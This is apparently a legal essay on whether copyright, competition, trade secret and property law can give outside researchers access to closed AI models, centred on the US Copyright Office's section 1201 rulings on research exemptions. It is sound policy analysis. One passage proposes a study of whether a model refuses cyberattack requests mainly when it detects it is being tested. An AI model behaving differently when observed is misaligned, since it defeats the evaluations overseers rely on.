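The Office sorts requests into numbered classes. Class 3 concerned an exemption the Librarian created in 2021, which lets researchers at non-profit colleges and universities break the locks on films and electronic books to build a corpus (a collection that software can analyse). The university had to own its copy of each work or hold a licence with no time limit, which was stricter than Europe's lawful access condition, where an ordinary subscription is enough. Researchers could view or listen to the works only to verify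 their findings.

The 2021 exemption let a university open its corpus to people from other institutions only so that they could collaborate or replicate its research. If a sociologist at another university wanted to search the historian's novels for scenes of heavy drinking, he had to join her project or build his own corpus by buying and decrypting the same ten thousand books.

Authors Alliance, which represents writers who want their work to be widely read, and other petitioners asked the Office to let universities share corpora for independent research. Publishers and the film industry objected. The Register recommended expanding the exemption, and the sociologist may now use the historian's corpus for his own project or for teaching. He uses his own login to reach the books on her university's servers through a secure connection, but the university may not send him a copy.

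This limit is meant to prevent market harm. If universities could share copies, one purchase could supply every campus in the country, and publishers would sell fewer books. Opponents also pointed to a market for mining licences, in which publishers and database companies sell access to collections prepared for analysis. A downloadable copy competes with those licences much more directly than a login that lets an outsider run searches. Each extra copy could also leak, and remote access lets outsiders do the same research without adding copies.

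The host university must use "effective security measures". These can be measures that universities and the interested copyright owners have agreed on. Without such an agreement, the university must protect the corpus with the measures it uses for its own highly confidential information, and it must describe those measures to any copyright owner who makes a reasonable request. The historian's university could not, for example, keep its patient records on a guarded server and the novels on a shared drive. The Second Circuit had relied on a similar comparison when it noted that Google protected its book scans as it protected its own secrets.

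The Register modified the rules on security and on viewing the works but left much of the exemption unchanged. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) notes that researchers must still obtain their copies legally and protect them adequately.

Class 3 helps show whether the law treats the value of research as a reason to limit owners' control. The sociologist's study would be equally valuable whether he logged in to the corpus or had a copy on his laptop, but the Register allowed only the login. The value was the same either way, so the difference came from the risk to the owners. The value still mattered, since a university that wanted to open its film collection to outsiders for entertainment would have had no case. Research seems to have made the request eligible, while the likely harm to owners determined how much the Register granted.

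The Class 3 exemption supports structured access to AI models by analogy. It lets a university allow outside researchers to log in and study its corpus, but not give them copies of the files. Running experiments on a closed model through the developer's servers resembles logging in to the corpus, while demanding the model's weights resembles asking for the files. But the exemption doesn't help a researcher whom the host turns away, because it permits the university to grant access without requiring it to.

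### Class 4: what the AI researchers asked for

IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) reports that the original Class 4 petition, from Jonathan Weiss of a company called Chinnu, asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. That is a narrower concern than safety, but others then widened the request. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that promotes security research, wanted to protect research on AI "trustworthiness", which includes bias, discrimination and other harmful output. HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security testers, supported the idea, as did academic AI researchers, some of whom were also asking developers to adopt a voluntary safe harbor.

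Most of the opponents came from the older copyright industries, including trade groups for film and music companies. A lawyer for the DVD Copy Control Association, which licenses the encryption on DVDs, took part in the hearing. The association has little stake in chatbots but an obvious interest in keeping new exemptions from being vague enough to cover DVDs.

The request was also vague. According to the transcript in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024), an official began by asking for examples of the problem. She asked which copyrighted works the supporters had in mind, whether they meant the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything), and which technical measures blocked them. The supporters had already had two rounds of written comments to explain this.

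The Register dealt with the vagueness by narrowing the class to computer programs, which excluded the books and pictures in a model's training data. She also limited it to good-faith research on generative AI rather than on all automated systems. She then considered whether this research would infringe copyright, and found that all four factors would favour fair use.

That conclusion makes sense after *Sega* and *Campbell*, since testers aim to find a model's flaws and their reports don't replace the model.

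This finding is the most valuable part of the record for the argument from copyright. The head of the US Copyright Office considered research on generative AI directly and concluded that copyright law would probably allow it. In the terms of premise 3, she grouped AI research with the research that earlier exceptions protect.

### Why the AI request failed

The request failed on causation. Its supporters complained about accounts, rate limits (caps on the number of requests a user may send) and guardrails (filters and refusals that stop a model from producing certain output). All three can obstruct research, but the supporters had to show that section 1201 was what prevented it.

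Rate limits and guardrails are unlikely to count as access controls. A rate limit restricts how much someone can use a service she can already reach. A guardrail changes the answer she gets, but her access to the program is the same whether the model answers or refuses. An account seems closer to an access control because it has a password, but a customer who logs in only sends text to the developer's computer and receives text back, and never gets to the code or the weights.

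The Register found that the harm came from companies' control of their own online platforms rather than from section 1201. A developer that dislikes a study can close the researcher's account without relying on copyright law, and could still have done this even if the Librarian had granted the exemption. It could also have sued the researcher for breach of contract or accused her of breaking the law against hacking.

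The Register also had reservations about approving research on servers that researchers have no right to use. Some of the supporters' wording copied the security exemption, which requires authorisation from whoever owns or operates the server. An exemption with that condition would mainly help people whom the developer had already agreed to let in, but dropping the condition would remove one of the legal barriers to entering someone else's computer without permission. Section 1201 offers no good solution because it only covers when people may bypass digital locks and provides no way to order a company to grant supervised access.

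The Register wrote that a denial "is not based on a policy determination" about the merits of an activity, and that Congress could create permanent exemptions where she lacked the power to grant them. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports a similar explanation from a Copyright Office official, who said this denial concerned the scope of section 1201, not the policy behind the research.

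The AI researchers passed the test that usually decides copyright disputes, but they lost because they needed something an exemption doesn't provide. This supports premise 3 but weakens the step from permission to duty. If copyright can only lift a ban, it can't help a researcher whose problem is that the developer won't give her access.

### What other parts of the government wanted

NTIA disagreed with the result. Its *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) supported an exemption for AI trustworthiness research, based largely on the one for security research. NTIA thought the supporters had met their burden on everything except showing that a relevant lock existed.

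NTIA also wrote that several of the measures on the supporters' list did not appear to fall under section 1201. If the Office agreed, NTIA wanted it to say so explicitly, because researchers who don't know whether they are breaking the law may give up useful work. If the Office found that the measures were covered, NTIA wanted it to grant the exemption. As a fallback, NTIA suggested interpreting the existing security exemption to cover at least some AI research.

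The two agencies therefore disagreed less than "support" and "deny" suggest. Both doubted that the ban on circumvention was the main obstacle and regarded the research as otherwise lawful. A clear statement from the Office that common testing methods don't involve circumvention would protect researchers from section 1201 about as well as an exemption would, and it wouldn't expire after three years. But courts don't have to follow the Office's view, whereas an exemption is a binding regulation.

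NTIA also urged the Office to ignore harm to a company's reputation when considering exemptions. It cited a comment from Author Services, a literary agency, which argued that letting people unlock consumer devices for repair would undermine manufacturers' control over their reputation. NTIA replied that section 1201 doesn't exist to give them that control, and that the records of past proceedings are full of companies using locks for purposes unrelated to copyright, including "software vendors resisting research that could uncover product flaws or vulnerabilities".

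NTIA's statement is relevant to premise 1, that society gains from research that owners would not license. NTIA was describing companies that had something to lose from the findings, and critics describe AI developers the same way. The statement is general, and NTIA has long opposed overbroad locks, so the statement is weaker evidence than a set of documented refusals would be. But NTIA had by then taken part in nine of these proceedings, and few other bodies have read so many of the complaints.

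The Justice Department's computer crime section also wrote to the Office, arguing that good-faith research into bias and other harmful output from AI systems deserved protection like that for security research, whether or not it fits the current definition of security research. The section's support is notable because it helps prosecute hackers and might be expected to worry about giving them an excuse. In 2022, the department announced that it would not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. But neither the letter nor the 2022 policy stops a developer from suing a researcher or closing her account.

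### How much weight the record can bear

In its June 2026 notice, the U.S. Copyright Office says it builds its record from the information that interested parties submit. In the 2024 proceeding, the record consisted of about fifty submissions on seven classes, three days of video hearings with speakers from nineteen groups, and some written answers to follow-up questions. This is good evidence of what the parties wanted and how officials reasoned, but poor evidence of how often developers obstruct safety research, since people who quietly dropped a project had little reason to write in.

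Because the supporters had the burden of proof, the Register could deny the request by finding only that they hadn't shown that section 1201 hinders AI research, not that it never does. The owner of the phone with the encrypted model might have made a stronger case than people who were testing chatbots through an account.

Another weakness NTIA identified is that neither side in these proceedings has much incentive to ask whether a measure really counts as an access control. Class 4 depended on that question. Supporters who said a measure didn't count would be arguing that they didn't need the exemption they had requested. Opponents are often copyright owners, who prefer a broad reading of section 1201, so they seldom want to argue that a measure falls outside it.

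The fair use finding has limits too. The Register was predicting how courts would treat a category of research rather than assessing a particular experiment. No court has to adopt her prediction, and a judge might rule differently on a researcher who copied an entire set of weights. The finding also predates the Third Circuit's ruling against Ross, in which the court emphasized whether the copying was necessary.

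I would put more weight on the finding about causation.

It depends much less on the details of the record, since a company can clearly close an account on its own service without relying on section 1201.

### The 2027 cycle

Petitions for the next proceeding were due on August 24, 2026, and the Office published its proposals on October 28. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register reviewed forty-three renewal petitions and intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

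Both main research exemptions are likely to continue. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists petitions to renew the exemptions for security research and for text and data mining. Gayed reports in an investment newsletter, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (2026), that the Office plans to renew them. Gayed also quotes the Office confirming, in a reply to the Association of American Publishers, that researchers may break digital locks under the mining exemption "to compile AI model training data sets". A university group that meets the conditions can therefore unlock books to train its own model, but the exemption does not give it access to anyone else's.

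The medical device exemption shows how copyright owners can use new evidence to challenge an exemption that was already granted. Gayed reports that AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, submitted sworn declarations from executives and argued that manufacturers license and sell servicing materials separately from the machines. The Office decided that this evidence might make its earlier record unreliable, so supporters of the exemption now have to go through the full process. If the Librarian ever granted an exemption for research on AI models, a developer that sold research access could try something similar by presenting each unlicensed study as a lost sale.

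The Office grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions, together with the medical device petition, into ten classes. Gayed names six: captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games (two classes) and repair. None of these concerns AI research, but one of the four he doesn't name might.

Supporters and neutral commenters have until December 7, 2026 to submit first comments. Opponents' comments are due on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. Gayed expects public hearings in the spring. If none of the ten classes covers AI research, supporters of an exemption for it have missed the deadline for this cycle, and on the usual timetable a new exemption could take effect in October 2030 at the earliest.

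## Legal theory: from permission to use to a duty to give access

The AI researchers in Class 4 wanted developers to leave the researchers' accounts open, but an exemption from section 1201 couldn't require that. In 1913 the American law professor Wesley Hohfeld distinguished the kind of legal relation an exemption creates from the kind these researchers wanted. He complained that judges used the word "right" for several different legal relations and then drew conclusions about one that followed only from another.

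### Privileges and claim-rights

A person has a privilege to do something if she has no duty to refrain from it. She has a claim-right if somebody else owes her a duty to let her do it or to help her do it.

A researcher who has a copyright exception but no access to the model is in the same position as the man in Hohfeld's shrimp salad example. The salad's owners tell the man that he may eat it if he can, but they don't promise to stay out of his way. He wrongs nobody by eating it, and an owner who grips the dish so firmly that he can't get at the salad doesn't wrong him either. Perhaps he ought to have a claim-right as well, but that would need a separate argument.

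Most research exceptions are privileges, and courts have refused to treat similar exceptions as rights that users can enforce. Chapdelaine (2013), in *The Ambiguous Nature of Copyright Users' Rights*, describes a French dispute over music CDs with copy locks. In 2006 a Paris court ordered Warner Music to remove the locks because they kept buyers from making the private copies that French law allowed. The court of appeal reversed the order, holding that private copying was a defence to infringement and couldn't be the basis of a claim against a record company. France's highest court agreed in 2008, and it had already reached the same result in a case about a DVD of *Mulholland Drive*. These buyers had paid for their discs, so they had a better case than someone who has never had a copy.

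The lawful access condition in European research exceptions assumes that researchers can already get access to the work. For books and journals, the condition ensures that they pay like everyone else. But the weights of a closed model are not for sale, so researchers cannot meet the condition by paying. If a legislature copied it word for word into an exception for AI research, the exception would help only researchers to whom developers had already given access.

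Legislators can also cancel a privilege by imposing a duty not to do what it allowed, as Congress did when it banned circumvention. Efroni, a legal scholar who analyses that ban in Hohfeld's terms, criticises a US court's theory that the ban gave owners no new right to prohibit access to their works. If Efroni is right, American law gives owners a claim-right to prevent access and gives researchers, at best, a privilege.

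### When courts call an exception a right

Some courts describe copyright exceptions as rights. In *CCH v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), legal publishers sued a Toronto law library whose staff photocopied cases and book extracts at lawyers' request. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled for the library under fair dealing, the Canadian counterpart of fair use. It called fair dealing "a user's right" that courts must not interpret restrictively, and held that lawyers who work for profit can be doing research.

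The library already had the books, however. Calling the exception a right affected how generously the judges read it, but it imposed no new duty on the publishers. Chapdelaine points out that Canada's copyright act gives owners many remedies and users none, which she regards as a serious obstacle to calling exceptions rights in Hohfeld's sense. She still thinks users should be able to bring claims when an owner blocks something that an exception clearly allows. Breakey's *User's Rights and the Public Domain* reports that most of the few writers who have considered the question directly have argued, often from Hohfeld's categories, that "user's rights" is the wrong term.

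In *CCH*, the court also listed the nature of the work among the factors that judges should consider. Copying an unpublished work may be fairer than copying a published one, because it could bring the work to a wider public, but confidentiality may count against the user. A closed model's weights are both unpublished and confidential. Safety researchers who want a copy would get little help from the first point, since they don't want to bring the weights to a wider public, and the second would count against them.

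The European Union's best-known statement about users' rights comes from a case that began with a refused request for access. In 2012 a German newspaper publisher applied to see eleven years of weekly military briefings on the army's deployments abroad, and the authorities refused on security grounds. The publisher then obtained a large proportion of the briefings by unknown means and put them online as the "Afghanistan papers". The German government sued it for copyright infringement.

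In *Funke Medien NRW* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union wrote that copyright exceptions "do themselves confer rights on the users of works". It also held that press freedom cannot justify exceptions beyond those listed in the EU's 2001 copyright directive. Germany's Federal Court of Justice later ruled that the publisher could publish the briefings it had, but this copyright ruling didn't oblige the government to release the ones the publisher had failed to get. The court considered only whether the publisher could use the documents, although the facts of the case included the government's refusal to give access.

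Borghi (2020), in *Exceptions as users' rights in EU copyright law*, explains that if exceptions were full rights, owners would have a duty not to restrict the uses they allow. He also separates two grounds for exceptions. Some exceptions mark where the author's entitlement stops, as when a critic quotes a novel. Others protect an interest from outside copyright, as when a library copies a decaying book to preserve it. The distinction affects premise 2, that the law limits owners' control because research is valuable. If the author's entitlement stops short of research, the law has removed an obstacle and has no reason to do more. If research is an interest that can outweigh the owner's, the same interest might sometimes justify a duty to help. Borghi thinks nearly all exceptions rest partly on both grounds, so copyright doctrine neither rules out such a duty nor establishes one.

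### Duties inside copyright law

Copyright law does contain some duties to help users. Article 6(4) of the EU's 2001 copyright directive requires owners to help people with legal access get past digital locks so they can use several exceptions, including one for scientific research. The rule originally excluded works offered online, on demand and under a contract. The EU dropped that exclusion for text and data mining for research in 2019, so the duty can now apply to a publisher that only licenses its database online.

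Britain implemented Article 6(4) in section 296ZE of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, which creates a claim-right in Hohfeld's sense. If a technological lock stops a researcher from doing what a copyright exception allows, she can complain to the Secretary of State, who can direct the owner to give her the means to do it. The owner's duty to obey is "a duty owed to the complainant", and she can sue if the owner ignores it. The government's *Guidance on the technological protection measures (TPMs) complaints process* lists private research and non-commercial text and data analysis among the exceptions the procedure covers.

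But section 296ZE doesn't apply to computer programs. It also doesn't apply to works available to the public online on demand under agreed terms, except for people with print disabilities. In every case, the complainant needs lawful access to the work. According to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Notices of complaint to the Secretary of State under s296ZE CDPA 1988* (2020), people had made ten complaints since 2003. None qualified for consideration, because nine concerned computer programs and the tenth concerned an on-demand service.

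A researcher who complained about a closed model would probably fail too. Section 296ZE excludes computer programs, and the developer could argue that the model is one. If a court disagreed, it would have to decide whether selling answers through an API makes the model itself available to the public. If so, the developer offers the model on demand under a contract, which the section also excludes. If not, the researcher lacks the lawful access to the model that the section requires.

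Legal deposit is a stronger duty, because the owner has to hand over a copy to someone who hasn't bought one. A British publisher must send the British Library a copy of each new printed book within a month of publication, at its own expense. Since 2013 the system has also covered electronic works, but a deposit library may let only one reader at a time view each one, on a computer the library controls. This looks a lot like structured access, except that the library holds the copy instead of the owner.

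The duty of legal deposit begins with publication, so an AI developer could argue that it owes no copy of its unpublished weights, just as a novelist owes the library no copy of an unpublished manuscript. The two cases differ because millions of people may use a closed model every day, while an unpublished manuscript affects nobody. A legislature could require deposit when a developer starts selling a model's answers. But legal deposit exists to preserve what a country has published, so the legislature would need another reason to demand unpublished weights. It would also have to address owners' property claims, since a US appeals court held in 2023 that demanding free copies from one small publisher was an unconstitutional taking.

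### What competition law can order

In European cases, competition law has gone further and forced companies to share material they had never offered to anyone. Each step in these cases is relevant to AI, although none concerned research.

In *Magill* (1995), broadcasters in Ireland and Britain each published a weekly guide to their own programmes and used copyright in the listings to stop a small Irish publisher from printing a guide to all of them. The EU's Court of Justice upheld an order to license the listings. It said that a dominant company's refusal to license is unlawful only in exceptional circumstances, and later rulings turned its reasons into a test:

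1. The material is indispensable for competing in a neighbouring market.
2. The refusal would eliminate competition in that market.
3. The refusal prevents a new product that consumers want.
4. The company has no objective justification for refusing.

In *Microsoft v Commission* (2007), the information was secret, unlike the broadcasters' listings, which were published every week. Microsoft had refused to tell rival makers of server software how its own servers communicated with Windows computers, and the European Commission ordered it to disclose the specifications. A lower EU court upheld the order, although Microsoft argued that the specifications were valuable trade secrets. The court also loosened the test. It accepted that a refusal can harm consumers by holding back technical development, even if nobody can identify a particular new product that it prevents.

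*Microsoft* is the best precedent for compelling access to something that was never published. The order required Microsoft to disclose specifications for how its software communicated, but not the source code. A developer would be making a similar disclosure if it let researchers run experiments on a model's activations without giving them the weights.

A safety researcher would still have trouble using the precedent. She would have to show that the developer dominates a market in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete. She would also have to show that the refusal shuts her out of a neighbouring market, and a professor who publishes her findings for free isn't trying to enter one. A company that sells independent safety evaluations has a better argument, since it could say that the developer wants to keep the testing of its models for itself. But it would still have to explain why it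 couldn't stay in business by evaluating other developers' models.

In 2025, the Court of Justice made it easier to claim access to a platform that a dominant company has built for others to use. In a case about Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen, it held that an outsider doesn't have to prove that access to such a platform is indispensable. The company may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security. By analogy, a dominant AI developer would have a weaker case for refusing a researcher an interface it offers to others than for refusing to build her a new one.

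American courts are much less willing to order sharing. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court refused to use antitrust law to make a telephone company share its network with rivals on better terms, and warned that forced sharing can discourage companies from investing. Antitrust law would therefore probably not help researchers in the United States much in getting access to AI models.

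### The reciprocity argument

Geiger and Jütte (2024), in *Copyright as an Access Right*, make the fullest case that copyright owners have a duty to give access. They wrote the study for two organisations that campaign for wider access to knowledge. They treat copyright as a social contract in which owners take on obligations in return for exclusive rights. An exception is no use to someone who can't get the work. A teacher, for example, can't show a class part of a film she can't obtain. They would therefore require owners to offer suitable terms, give libraries and research organisations an enforceable right to obtain copies at a reasonable price, and create an EU regulator to supervise the system.

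This proposal would remove the assumption that the researcher already has access. If a legislature adopted it, copyright law would include a duty to give access. But the proposal responds to owners who use their exclusive rights to restrict access, and a developer can keep its weights private without any exclusive right, just as a person can keep a diary in a locked desk without copyright. The developer could say that it never accepted this social contract and would rather give up any copyright in its weights than open them to researchers.

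Supporters of compelled access can reply that developers owe access for a different reason. Developers trained their models on other people's books and pictures, often without asking, and defended this with copyright exceptions. Having benefited from limits on other owners' control, they should, on this argument, accept limits on their own. Borghi describes a related problem, saying that companies can often gain something close to exclusive ownership over the benefits of users' rights.

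Most of the exceptions that AI developers rely on are not research exceptions, though they are sometimes described that way. Meta won *Kadrey* under general fair use. A commercial developer in the EU would normally rely on the general text and data mining exception in Article 4, and Britain's exception excludes commercial research. LAION did rely on a research exception, but it is a non-profit. The argument therefore has to be that developers benefited from copyright exceptions in general, which weakens its connection to research.

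A better reply is that developers asked only for permission to use what they could already get. Anthropic bought printed books and scanned them, and the judge in *Bartz* held that this was fair use. Anthropic didn't ask the judge to make novelists hand over unpublished drafts. If reciprocity means that developers must give others the freedom they claimed for themselves, researchers may analyse whatever they can lawfully reach, but they can't demand the weights, because nobody had to give the developers anything comparable.

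This reply works against a duty to provide access, but it makes it harder for developers to use their own terms to block research. Suppose a developer trained on web pages whose terms banned automated copying, and argued that the public benefit of the training outweighed those terms. It can't easily then argue that its own terms should stop a university from reverse engineering the model through a lawful account. It would have to explain why research on its model is less valuable than the training was, or more harmful. Security might be a reason in some cases, but it wouldn't justify a ban on harmless experiments.

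A legislature could also offer future developers a bargain under which they may train on protected works without permission if they let qualified researchers study the resulting model. This avoids the complaint that developers never agreed to give access, since a developer that disliked the bargain could license its training data instead. But the duty to give access would fall on the wrong models. A company rich enough to license everything could keep a very dangerous model closed, while a student who trained a small poetry generator on scraped verse would owe access to any qualified researcher. The legislature could exempt small models, but then a model's danger would determine who owes access, and the copying would hardly matter. Authors might also ask why researchers, rather than they, should get something in return for the use of their books.

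### Five steps of legal help

"Access for researchers" can mean anything from a promise not to sue them to a new laboratory inside the company. Each of the following steps requires more of the developer than the last and depends on an additional premise.

1. Immunity from suit. The developer can't sue a researcher for copyright infringement or circumvention because of research that meets the conditions. The premise is that this research does the developer no harm that copyright law should prevent. In Hohfeld's terms she gets a privilege, and the developer has to do nothing.
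2. Void contract terms. The developer can't enforce a term that forbids the protected research. This requires the premise that companies shouldn't be able to cancel a public permission with a form that users must accept. The EU already applies it to mining by research organisations. Hohfeld would say that the developer loses a power, because it can no longer create a duty for the researcher by contract.
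3. Protection from account bans. The developer can't close a researcher's account because of protected research, though it may still close it for fraud or non-payment. The premise is that a company that sells to the general public shouldn't be free to refuse a customer for studying its product. This is the first claim-right on the list, since the developer now has to go on serving someone it wants to drop.
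4. Entry to existing interfaces. The developer must admit qualified researchers to tools that it already offers to some outsiders, such as fine-tuning or an interface for chosen evaluators. The extra premise is that a developer shouldn't pick its examiners according to what they are likely to find. Since the tool exists, the developer can't easily claim that it is impossible to provide.
5. New white-box access. The developer must build a way to inspect the model's internals, even if it has never let an outsider do so. The premise here is that the model poses a serious risk to the public which nobody can assess properly without this access, and that the benefit of assessing it outweighs the cost to the developer and the danger of a leak.

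The reasoning behind research exceptions supports immunity from suit and, in countries with a contract override rule, the voiding of contract terms. Protection from account bans is harder to classify. The European rule on digital locks is a partial precedent, because it stops owners from using technology to defeat an exception for people who already have access, and closing an account can have the same effect. But the research exceptions do not oblige a publisher to renew a university's subscription. Laws that protect employees who report wrongdoing are a better model. They let an employer dismiss people for most reasons, but not for making a report. A law on account bans would have the same practical difficulty as those laws, because the researcher would have to show why the developer closed her account, and the developer has most of the evidence.

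Competition law gives some support for compelling access to existing interfaces, but only against dominant companies. The argument for new white-box access depends on danger to the public, a premise that comes from safety regulation. In *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017) compare the private algorithms that select people's news and advertising with banking, another industry that outsiders can't easily see into. Banks have to disclose information by law and undergo stress tests and independent audits, and they say that society lacks similar tools for personalised media. Bank audits are justified because a bank's failure can hurt people who never dealt with it, not because of an exception in copyright law. A supporter of new white-box access would have to show that AI models can similarly harm people who don't use them.

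### One experiment, three requests

A university group suspects that a closed model refuses to help with cyberattacks mainly when it recognises that someone is testing it. The group could ask for any of three kinds of access:

- a black-box test, in which it sends 20,000 requests from an ordinary account, half of them written to look like tests and half like ordinary work, and compares how often the model refuses
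- a remote study of activations, in which it runs code on the developer's servers to find and suppress any internal pattern that marks a conversation as a test, and takes away only the measurements
- a copy of the weights, which it would use to do the same experiment on the university's own computers.

The table scores each request against the seven criteria that the copyright laws share.

| Criterion | Black-box test | Remote study of activations | Copy of the weights |
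|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Met | Met | Met |
| Beneficiary | Met | Met | Met |
| Lawful access | Met while the account is open | Not met unless the developer agrees | Not met unless the developer agrees |
| Amount needed | Met | Met if black-box testing can't answer the question | Doubtful if the remote study can answer it |
| Security | Met | Probably met, since the weights don't move | Doubtful, and depends on the university |
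| No market substitute | Met | Met | Doubtful, since a leaked copy could replace the service |
| No override by contract | An override rule would help | No existing agreement to override | No existing agreement to override |

The black-box test does well on every criterion, and the group's main worries are that the developer will enforce its terms or ban the group's account. Immunity from suit, a rule voiding those terms and protection from account bans would deal with both. But the group might find that the model refuses 90 percent of the requests that look like tests and 60 percent of the others, and not learn why the rates differ. The model may recognise tests, or the test-like requests may sound more dangerous.

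The remote study could separate these explanations, and it fails only on lawful access. Its other scores can't make up for that failure, because lawful access is a strict condition in the EU and Britain, and a US ruling that excused any copying in the study still wouldn't let the group log in. The group needs access to the developer's existing interface if the developer already runs one for other evaluators, and new white-box access if it doesn't.

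A request for a copy has the same problem with lawful access and also raises doubts about the amount copied, security and market substitution. The Register's decision in Class 3, which let outside researchers log in to a collection but not take the files, suggests that these doubts would defeat the request if remote study were enough for the research.

There are also reasons to prefer a copy. In a remote study, the developer can watch the experiments and may be able to work out what the group suspects. The group also has to trust that the model on the server is the one customers use, and another university may be unable to repeat the work after the developer retires the model. An independent host that held the weights and checked them against the deployed model could solve much of this without giving the group a copy. If no such host existed and the group had evidence that the developer had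 interfered with an earlier study, its request for a copy would be stronger on the amount needed, because it could no longer rely on a remote study. The request would be no stronger on security, because the developer's interference has no bearing on whether the university could keep the weights safe.

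## Trade secret and property rulings: when the state may force disclosure

A developer can claim its weights as a trade secret as well as under copyright. The weights almost certainly qualify as a trade secret, and so does much of what the developer knows about training the model. A law that settled every copyright question in the researchers' favour would still have to deal with the trade secret claim.

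### Why trade secret law has no research exception

Copyright limits copying even by people who have bought the book, so a legislature that wants to let historians mine novels has to write an exception. Trade secret law forbids much less. It mainly targets people who get a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or a broken promise of confidence, and people who use or reveal secrets obtained that way. A chemist who buys a soft drink may work out its secret formula and publish it without a research exception.

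Article 3 of the EU's trade secrets directive (Directive 2016/943) lists lawful ways to acquire a trade secret. They include independent discovery, and studying, taking apart or testing a product that is available to the public or that the tester lawfully has. The article also permits any acquisition, use or disclosure that EU or national law requires or allows. Article 5 protects people who reveal a secret while exercising freedom of expression, to expose wrongdoing in the public interest, or to protect another legitimate interest recognised by law. A journalist with leaked documents about a dangerous model might rely on Article 5. But neither article entitles anyone to see a secret that its holder refuses to disclose.

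The US Defend Trade Secrets Act, also from 2016, likewise allows reverse engineering and independent discovery. Its protection for people who reveal secrets is narrower, covering someone who tells a government official or a lawyer in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It would not protect an engineer who thought her employer's model was dangerous but legal and revealed its secrets to a newspaper.

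A researcher with black-box access is in a fairly good position under both laws, because she is testing a product that the developer offers to the public. The developer's terms are again an obstacle, since the EU directive's preamble lets parties ban reverse engineering by contract unless another law limits that freedom. The scale of the testing may matter too. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A study that sends 20,000 requests to learn whether a model recognises tests is much smaller in scale.

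None of these routes gives a researcher access to the weights, which aren't for sale, so inspecting them requires either permission or a statute. A statute would override trade secret protection. Article 1 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive preserves laws that require companies to disclose secrets to the public or to public authorities in the public interest. It doesn't mention private researchers, but Article 3 would cover them, because it makes acquiring a trade secret lawful when the law requires or allows it. The limits on compelled access come instead from constitutional protections for property and speech.

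### Pesticide data

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the only Supreme Court ruling on whether disclosing a trade secret can be such a taking.

To sell a pesticide in the United States, Monsanto had to register it with the federal government and submit health, safety and environmental data. The company had spent more than $23 million producing that data. It sued over a 1978 law that let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publish the data and let competitors rely on it in their own applications.

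The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. It then asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, meaning a good reason to count on secrecy when it gave the government the data. The answer depended on the date. As the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) explains, the Court distinguished three periods:

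- Before 1972 the law was silent about disclosure. Monsanto was in an industry that the public had long worried about and the government had long regulated, so without an express promise it couldn't count on secrecy.
- Between 1972 and 1978 the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and barred the EPA from publishing what they had marked. Publishing that data could be a taking, because the government would be breaking its own promise.
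- After 1978 the law said openly that the EPA could disclose safety data. A company that submitted data anyway was accepting a known condition in return for the right to sell, and the Court wrote that this "can hardly be called a taking".

Monsanto could avoid the condition by selling its pesticides only abroad. Where there had been a taking, the Court still wouldn't block the disclosure, because Monsanto could sue the government for payment afterwards.

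The 1978 law still kept manufacturing and quality control processes secret, and it barred the EPA from giving submitted data to foreign or multinational pesticide makers without the submitting company's consent. Congress separated information about what a product does to people from information about how to make it. A finding that a model behaves differently during tests belongs with the safety data. The weights are closer to the manufacturing process, since anyone who has them can run the product. Letting the university group study activations remotely fits this division much better than giving it a copy of the weights.

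### Whether permission to sell is a fair exchange

Monsanto got a registration in return for its data. Courts have disagreed about what else counts as an exchange.

In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law requiring tobacco companies to give the state a list of the additives in each brand of cigarette, in order of weight. The state could publish a list if publishing it could reduce risks to public health and if the attorney general advised that it wouldn't be a taking. Philip Morris and other companies sued. A federal law already required ingredient lists, but those didn't say which company or brand used an ingredient, and the government had to keep them confidential.

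In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, struck down the ingredient rules as a taking. According to the lead opinion, the companies had good reason to expect secrecy, and publication would destroy the value of their recipes. The opinion also rejected the state's comparison with Monsanto's registration because cigarettes were legal, so Massachusetts wasn't granting a special benefit by letting the companies keep selling them.

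*Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023) applied a similar idea to copyright. Valancourt is a small press that reprints forgotten novels, mostly to order. US law requires publishers to send two copies of each published work to the Copyright Office for the Library of Congress. In 2018 the Office demanded copies of more than 300 of Valancourt's books and threatened fines. The government argued that Valancourt owed the books in exchange for copyright protection. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected that argument because copyright is now automatic, with or without a deposit, so Valancourt was getting nothing in return for its books.

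The same reasoning would defeat a law that demanded a copy of a model's weights in return for copyright protection the developer already had. But the court was dealing with printed books, and a developer that sends someone a file keeps the original. A court might therefore treat a demand for weights as a trade secret case and look at what the developer would lose.

The Ninth Circuit was more favorable to the state in *Stolfi*. Oregon requires a drug maker to report its costs, profits and reasons for the increase to a state agency when a drug costs at least $100 a month and its price rose by 10 percent or more in a year. The agency posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. The drug industry's trade association argued that every use of this public-interest exception would be a taking.

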